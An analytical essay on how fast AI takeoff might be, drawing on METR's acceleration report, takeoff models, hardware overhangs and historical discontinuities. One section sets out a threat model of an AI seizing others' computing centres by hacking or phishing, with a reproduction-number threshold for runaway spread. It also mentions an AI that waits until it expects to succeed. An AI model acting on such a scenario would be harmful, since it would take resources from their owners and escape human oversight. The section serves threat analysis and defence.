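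AI now seems to speed up research well before it can replace the field's researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on access to internal evidence, found that AI capabilities at the company were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Anthropic kept most of the evidence that METR found most informative out of the public version, so outsiders can't check how strong it is.

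Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much research labour would have to increase to double the overall pace of progress. Software is only one source of progress, so it would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and compute doesn't speed up, labour must increase by the square of that, or 4- to 9-fold. Because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12-fold. The calculation assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute, and stronger bottlenecks would require an even larger increase in labour.

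### Do weaker AIs transform the economy first?

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives a different reason to expect a slow takeoff. He argues that before anyone builds an AI powerful enough to transform the world overnight, people will already be using a slightly weaker one to change the world nearly as much. He therefore expects the economy to be growing very fast by the time the more powerful one arrives.

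Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Suppose output now takes 15 years to double, and each doubling takes two-thirds as long as the last. The doublings take 15, 10, 6.7, 4.4, 3, 2, 1.3 and 0.9 years, so the takeoff counts as slow. If a nine-month doubling directly followed a 15-year one, the takeoff would count as fast. A slow takeoff brings large economic changes earlier than a fast one, because weaker AIs already have big effects.

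If progress is smooth, weaker versions will almost certainly come before stronger ones. But they will transform the economy first only if people put them to use before the stronger versions arrive. If companies need three years to reorganise around an AI that can do a day's work, and an AI that can do a month's work follows after 19 months, the second arrives while the economy is still adjusting to the first.

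The evidence so far is mixed. People have found valuable uses for AI systems well short of an expert researcher. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which was earning at a rate of over $2.5 billion a year early in 2026. But METR found that the pace of AI progress at one company had doubled while world output was growing far too slowly to double in four years. Developers can adopt a new model faster than other companies can. I think this is the weakest point in Christiano's argument, because smooth progress in ability need not produce smooth growth in output if adoption takes longer than the gap between milestones.

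### Gaps between milestones in takeoff models

Forecasters have used the same kind of arithmetic in models where AI speeds up its own development. The best-known early model is in Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023), which he wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It measures takeoff from AI that could do 20% of the world's cognitive work, by economic value, to AI that could do all of it.

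Davidson's model sets both milestones in effective compute. His best guess was that training the second AI would take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and that training the first would take a ten-thousandth of that. How quickly developers cross that gap depends on how much they spend on chips, how fast chips and algorithms improve, and how much AI automates. His median estimate for crossing it was about three years. Ten-thousandfold growth is 13.3 doublings, so effective compute would have to double every 2.7 months on average to grow that much in three years. Whitfill and colleagues' figures for 2019 to 2025 imply that effective compute grew about 14-fold a year. At that rate, crossing the gap would take three and a half years with no help from AI.

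The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario had a much shorter gap, with AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's quantitative predictions with what had happened in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, they calculated, the takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. They also expected compute and staff to grow more slowly, which would delay it further. By July, new data had raised the estimate of the pace to about 75%.

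The group's newer model first used only time horizons to set the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to set it, based on developers' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers. This was partly because nobody knows which time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough.

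The next milestone in the model is the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up AI, even if those researchers were the best in the world. In April, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2028, and in August he gave a 50% chance of the Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. These dates are about six months apart, though he made the forecasts in different months, and the difference between two medians isn't the same as the median time between the milestones.

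| Model | Milestones | What sets the distance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | 20% to 100% of cognitive work | 10,000-fold effective compute | about 3 years |
| *AI 2027* | Automated coding to superintelligence | Research speed-up from each AI | about 1 year |
| *AI 2027* at 65% of its pace | The same | The same | about 18 months |
| *AI 2027* at 75% of its pace | The same | The same | about 16 months |
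| Kokotajlo, 2026 | Automated Coder to Superhuman AI Researcher | Time horizons, coding speed-up or revenue | about 6 months |

The gaps start from different milestones, so the table doesn't show that forecasters have simply become more pessimistic about how much time there will be. AI that can do 20% of cognitive work is a much lower starting point than AI that has taken over programming.

METR's report on Anthropic changed the dates again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started from the twofold acceleration METR reported and its guess that perhaps 80% of it was due to AI, and calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. By that measure, reality was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All the group's forecasters now think the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

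An earlier start doesn't have to mean a shorter takeoff. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects full automation of AI research much sooner than he did before, but is only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. He argues that a doubled pace of progress rules out the strictest views on compute bottlenecks, because more labour has already had a large effect. Bottlenecks could still become serious a little later, which would make the gap after full automation longer than the short gaps before it would lead us to expect.

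### Which measure should be smooth?

A measure is useful for predicting when milestones will arrive only if it grows smoothly and each milestone corresponds to a known level on it. Measures that meet both conditions well are hard to find.

In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only once they have shown adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

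Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. It is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that came next. If those probabilities are 1/2 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

Perplexity is about as smooth a measure as AI research has. Its logarithm is the prediction error that Gundlach and colleagues tracked in their experiments. In their fit for the Transformer, every tenfold increase in training compute cut the avoidable part of the error by about 19%. Developers can therefore estimate a large model's perplexity before training it. They can also calculate perplexity from any new text, without hiring experts to time tasks.

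Perplexity lacks a connection to the milestones. Nobody knows which perplexity a model needs to automate AI research, and there may be no single answer. In a December reply for Anthropic, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to work through hard problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A limit on perplexity might therefore have missed the large gains from early reasoning models.

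Kaplan also argues that the measure is easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. If a rule limited how well a model could predict text, a developer could stop pretraining just short of the limit and put the rest of its compute into post-training. Perplexity would then depend on the rule and become an increasingly poor measure of what the models could do. Perplexity per token is also hard to compare between companies, because it depends on how a model divides text into tokens.

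Time horizons are closer to the milestones and less regular. Lifland and colleagues now prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading developers. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they subtract 1 and estimate how quickly the remainder doubles. If AI made programmers 1.5 times as fast today, and an Automated Coder would make them 5 times as fast, the remainder would have to grow from 0.5 to 4. That is three doublings, or 18 months if each takes six. (These figures are only an illustration.)

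Uplift is close to what we want to predict, at least for the automation of programming. But most of the data comes from people's own estimates of how much faster they work, which can be badly wrong. The data also covers too short a period to tell whether the remainder doubles at a steady rate.

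## When does smooth progress still lead to a sudden change?

Smooth progress can still lead to a sudden change if plenty of spare hardware is available when the first human-level AI arrives. It could also do so if AI becomes just good enough at breaking into computers that each computer it takes over helps it take over more than one other.

### Why a late takeoff would be sharper than an early one

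Shulman and Sandberg argued in 2010 that the later human-level AI arrived, the more sudden its effects would be. Sandberg's summary, *Why early singularities are softer*, gives the reasoning:

1. More hardware makes an AI more effective, because it can run faster, think better or work as many copies.
2. If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the hardware its researchers can afford.
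3. They will have little left over for more copies, so at first the AI's growth depends on getting more hardware.
4. If software is the limit, hardware keeps improving after it is good enough for human-level AI.
5. When somebody finally finds the right software, many copies can run at once, or a much faster or larger version.

A takeoff should therefore be gradual if it comes early and sharp if it comes late. Sandberg thought it was hard to make a coherent case for a takeoff that was both late and smooth.

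The size of this hardware overhang depends on how late the software is. Suppose the hardware a project can afford doubles every two years, and the software arrives ten years after that hardware could first run one copy of it. The project can then run 2^5, or 32, copies. The table also shows what happens if hardware triples every year, as the world's stock of AI chips has recently done.

| Delay before the software arrives | Copies if hardware doubles every two years | Copies if hardware triples every year |
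|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 2 years | 2 | 9 |
| 5 years | 6 | 243 |
| 10 years | 32 | 59,049 |

Hardware is unlikely to triple every year for a decade, but at present rates even a short delay creates a large overhang.

Sandberg considered a sharp takeoff dangerous because most societies would be unprepared after years of disappointing results, and whoever was ahead would be tempted to neglect safety. He thought slowing hardware progress might help, but doubted anybody would want to do it.

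The argument's weakest assumption is that the software arrives all at once. Sandberg expects software progress to be slow because inventions build on one another, so 10,000 researchers probably can't do in one year what 1,000 could do in ten. This explains why human-level AI might come late, but not why the last step would be large. If human-level AI takes ten inventions, an AI with nine of them may already be useful enough to fill much of the spare hardware.

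### Is hardware piling up unused today?

Shulman and Sandberg's reasoning implies that a takeoff that began now would be early. Developers are buying hardware about as fast as they can get it, and a chip shortage limits how many data centres they can build. Software has also improved fairly steadily, whereas Sandberg expected "slow, intermittent and possibly unpredictable progress" if software was the limit.

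An early takeoff could still be much faster than Sandberg imagined. He expected growth to start at about the pace of Moore's law, the trend for the number of components on a chip to double about every two years. The world's AI computing power now grows ninefold in two years. Once AI does the research, software improvements can also sustain growth without new chips.

Step 3 also leaves out the difference between training a model and running it. Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days, or about 167 billion a day. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as generating one, so the same chips could afterwards generate about 500 billion tokens a day. If a researcher's working day equals 500,000 tokens, that matches the daily output of a million researchers. Chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train, so the real number might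 be several times lower. Even so, the first human-level AI could start work as hundreds of thousands of copies, even if hardware had been the limit all along.

Those copies would bring a sudden change only if they were much better than what the chips were running before. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, from AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI is likely to develop, illustrates this with audio players. A company can copy a new player onto millions of computers at once, but each of those computers already has a slightly worse one. Similarly, a developer's chips already run huge numbers of copies of its previous model. The size of the change therefore depends on how much better the new model is, multiplied by the number of copies.

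### Would the spare resources still be there?

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* suggested that a human-level AI might improve very quickly because its developers could easily buy far more hardware and the AI could read the whole internet. In *Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 reading group's discussion of the chapter with this argument, one participant replied that developers would have used up both resources by the time the AI reached human level. An AI that reads very fast would probably have read most of the internet while it was still learning to read.

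The reply has held up well for text and rented chips, since developers went on to train language models in much this way. In pretraining, a model learns from trillions of tokens, many of them from the web, long before it can do an expert's job. Developers also didn't leave the hardware until the end. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, mostly in 2022, which would have taken a machine with AlphaGo's 0.5 petaflops nearly 1,300 years.

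Others in the group looked for exceptions. One suggestion was that an AI might be unable to use a resource at all until it reaches some level of ability. One participant answered that this would still leave the sudden jump in ability unexplained. Reading involved no such jump, since even weak language models gained from more text. Another possible exception is that a human-level AI could earn or steal resources that its developers couldn't get. That would matter greatly to a few people in a basement, but much less to a company that already has some of the world's largest clusters.

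A different exception fits language models better. An AI that already reads and writes far faster than people will be well beyond human level overall by the time its weakest skill matches theirs. AI Impacts replies that people can usually supply the missing skill until then, so most of the benefit comes early. For example, drivers use computers to navigate but still steer themselves. But AI Impacts concedes that this doesn't work for speed, because a fast computer can't make a human driver react faster.

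The same problem arises in research. Suppose an AI works 100 times as fast as a person, and people do whatever it can't. When the AI can do 90% of a project, the project runs about 9 times as fast as it would with people alone. At 99% it runs about 50 times as fast, and at 100% it runs 100 times as fast. Going from 90% to 100% may be a small, smooth step in ability, yet it makes the project run about 11 times as fast. Bottlenecks in experiments or chips would reduce this gain.

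### When stolen computers help to win more

An AI could also gain hardware by taking it, which may create a real threshold. A comment in *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* (2019), a discussion among researchers on the Alignment Forum, describes an AI that takes over somebody else's computing centre by hacking or phishing and expands into it. The extra hardware makes the AI more capable, so it can take over better-protected centres, and so on. An AI slightly too weak for this would probably get caught early, while a slightly stronger one might keep growing.

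The commenter contrasted this with an ordinary hardware overhang. If one AI can make good use of spare hardware, a slightly worse AI will usually have arrived earlier and made fairly good use of the same machines, so the overhang disappears gradually. Another participant objected that a conceptual breakthrough could come between the two AIs, leaving the earlier one unable to use the hardware at all. That scenario is Shulman and Sandberg's late takeoff, and it requires a jump in software, which the hacking argument does not.

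We can describe the threshold with a reproduction number, R, as epidemiologists do for diseases. Here R is the average number of further centres that an AI wins from each centre before it loses that one:

R = attempts per day × chance of success × days before the owner removes the AI

Suppose the AI makes one attempt a day from each centre and succeeds 5% of the time. R is then 0.9 if owners take 18 days to remove it and 1.1 if they take 22. The table shows what happens on average when the AI starts with one centre, assuming each capture is independent of the others.

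| R | Centres taken in total, including the first | Chance that the AI loses them all |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100% |
| 1.1 | grows until targets run out, if it survives | 82% |
| 1.5 | grows until targets run out, if it survives | 42% |
| 2 | grows until targets run out, if it survives | 20% |

Smooth progress can cross this threshold quickly. The AI Security Institute estimates that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months. As an illustration, if the chance of success doubled at the same rate, which it need not, R would rise from 0.9 to 1.1 in about six weeks. A break-in at the start of that period would stop after about ten centres, but one at the end might not stop.

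Extra hardware makes the threshold even sharper, because it raises R. For example, if R is 0.95 for an AI with one centre and rises by 0.1 each time its holdings grow tenfold, an AI that starts with one centre will probably lose everything. An AI that starts with ten has an R of 1.05, so it tends to grow, and its growth speeds up as it gains more centres. A lucky start, or a developer with a large cluster of its own, could therefore determine whether an AI grows or loses everything.

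Defenders can lower R. If they remove intruders twice as fast, R halves. One participant in the thread wondered whether an AI could take even a second centre before somebody noticed it in the first. Weaker AI systems will also have attacked the easiest targets earlier, giving owners a reason to fix them. If defences improve as quickly as the AI does, R may never reach 1.

Failed attempts would also give warning. Even at an R of 1.1, about five attempts in six die out, and people could learn from them. Participants in the thread expected some AI systems to take risks that a careful human wouldn't, which makes early failures more likely. In the summer of 2026, models from several companies reached real outside systems. This gave some warning, though it happened during security tests and not in an attempt to collect hardware. People would have a harder time learning from a cautious AI, because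 it could wait until it expected to succeed.

Ordinary markets smooth out many thresholds, but perhaps not one that involves theft. AI Impacts imagines that a gun becomes a hundred times as useful once its bullets reach 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would then spend up to almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so the better gun would arrive early at a much higher price, and buyers would see no sudden jump in value for money. Developers racing to automate AI research may behave similarly. The reasoning applies less well to theft, because a thief doesn't pay for the hardware and most developers are trying to prevent the theft.

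Even a runaway spread might add little for an AI that already runs on a leading developer's clusters.

### How often has technology jumped in the past?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020) examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from building heights to the speed of messages across the Atlantic, to find out how common sudden advances are. The researchers extended each past trend forward and calculated how many years early each advance had arrived. For example, if a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been growing by two a year, we would expect 610 now. A new result of 800 would be 100 years' progress in five years, a discontinuity of 95 years.

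They called a discontinuity large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if they judged that it clearly departed from the earlier trend.

| Kind of discontinuity | Number | Trends with at least one | Events responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 88 | 20 | 63 |
| At least 100 years | 39 | 15 | 29 |
| At least 10 years and robust | 20 | 16 | 15 |
| At least 100 years and robust | 14 | 12 | 10 |

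The average trend had a 0.1% chance of a large, robust discontinuity in any year, but such jumps produced 14% of all the progress. These figures are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts (2019) looked for cases that seemed likely to contain jumps, and it describes its selection as heavily skewed towards large discontinuities. A separate survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found 12 big discontinuities among 50 technologies and guessed that about 4 would meet the stricter standard. That is 8% of technologies, compared with 32% of AI Impacts' trends, and the survey suggests that 8% may still be too high.

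Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that several of the ten clearest cases of discontinuous progress involve thresholds. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liners in 1909, but early aeroplanes couldn't fly far enough to cross the Atlantic. Their speed and range improved without a sudden jump, but the record for crossing speed jumped in 1919, when the first non-stop flight across averaged about four times the liners' record.

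Nuclear weapons are an even closer parallel to the hacking argument. A nuclear chain reaction keeps going only if each splitting atom causes, on average, at least one more to split, which requires a critical mass of material. Weight for weight, the best explosives before 1945 were about twice as powerful as TNT, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful.

Some of these jumps were predictable. A missile has to travel extremely fast to cross the Atlantic unpowered, so the first one to do so was bound to break the speed record for delivering weapons by a wide margin. Grace notes that anyone who compared the progress of rockets and aeroplanes could have predicted this. The equivalent for hacking would be to track the AI's success rate and how long owners take to remove it, since overall losses might look small until R was close to 1.

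The study contains little direct evidence about AI. The ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 had no discontinuity of ten years or more. Image recognition didn't have one either when AlexNet, an influential neural network, won a major competition in 2012, though the researchers had only two years of earlier results to compare it with. AI Impacts hasn't seen a convincing argument that AI is more likely to jump than other technologies, but considers the question open.

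A low rate of past jumps is also less reassuring than it seems. AI Impacts measures a jump in years of progress at the previous rate, and AI improves so fast that even an enormous jump amounts to only a few years. Suppose a new model could do tasks a thousand times as long as the previous one could. That is about ten doublings, or 3.6 years of progress at METR's rate of one every 131 days. AI Impacts wouldn't count that as even a moderate discontinuity, but it would take AI from an hour's work to about six months' work in one step.

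*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* argues that takeoff could last less than a year even if progress is continuous, because the curve might be very steep. If software efficiency doubled every week and a developer released a model every two months, each release would be about 400 times as efficient as the last. Everyone except the developer would see this smooth progress as a series of leaps.

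### Could a new kind of AI need very little hardware?

The change would be most abrupt if the next kind of AI needed hardly any hardware. Yudkowsky long argued that a small team might build an AI that went from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. He thought human brains and institutions were so inefficient that an AI would be far better at AI research and would quickly improve itself.

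*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on self-improvement. Byrnes expects that language models will never become superintelligent, because they learn mainly by imitating human text and are therefore limited by existing human knowledge. The human brain shows that a different method can work. Its design must be simple enough to fit in our genome, yet people with essentially the same design invented farming, science and computers. Byrnes thinks somebody will find a similarly powerful learning method, probably 5 to 25 years after he wrote.

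His estimates of what it would need are tiny by today's standards:

- Training would take less than a thousandth of the compute that GPT-4 used, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.
- Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take up to 30 person-years of research.
- That step would last two years at most, and a single training run might cover all of it.

Ten H100s running at 30% of their peak rate could do 2 × 10^22 FLOP in about 39 days. Colossus 2, the largest data centre, could do the same in about 30 seconds. If Byrnes is right, the world already has an enormous hardware overhang, because the chips companies bought for language models could run a far more efficient kind of AI. Heavy spending on hardware shows that hardware limits the present kind of AI, but it doesn't rule out a late, sharp takeoff with another kind.

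Byrnes pointed to the Riemann hypothesis as evidence that a simple discovery can take a very long time. This famous math problem still had no proof when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. He expects language models to be at most useful tools for finding the new method, which is harder to believe now that AI does original mathematics and a growing share of AI research. He also says it wouldn't matter much to him if they did find it, because his concern is what happens next.

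A long comment on the essay makes the main case against him. People would probably first build a weaker version of the new AI, which would need a huge cluster to run, and combine it with language models. The commenter expects somebody to automate large parts of AI research on such a cluster more than a year before anybody could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. A simple idea can also take years to develop. The core of a modern language model would fit in a 30-page guide, but getting from there to today's systems took many years of research.

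How sudden the change is depends heavily on how efficient the first useful version is. The commenter imagines it might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts. If software became ten times more efficient each year, closing that gap would take three years. Byrnes replies to this kind of argument that a smooth takeoff needs some obstacle that is slow to remove, and he can't see what it would be. He thinks that once researchers understood the brain in outline, they could quickly fill in the missing details from 100,000 existing neuroscience papers.

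Byrnes cites AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, as a system that was hard to bring up to a skilled human's level but needed little extra work to go far beyond it. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, its predecessor AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the world's 1,000th best Go player to somewhat above the best. The commenter answers that progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast, and that Go and chess programs as a whole took many years to pass through the human range. They also estimate that going from a skilled human's level to a strongly superhuman one would need 30 to 300 times as much compute. With tenfold software progress a year and no extra hardware, that would take about 18 to 30 months.

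Imitation might also smooth the transition. Byrnes's new AI would learn mostly from its own experience, as people do, but developers could still train it on human text if that made early versions more useful, and they would have a strong commercial reason to try.

The history of AI so far supports the commenter's view, since new methods have usually needed a lot of hardware and further work before they became very capable. But that history mostly covers the kinds of AI that Byrnes expects the new kind to replace. He also expects the new kind to look unimpressive and attract little attention until shortly before it becomes superintelligent, so a lack of early signs would be weak evidence against him.
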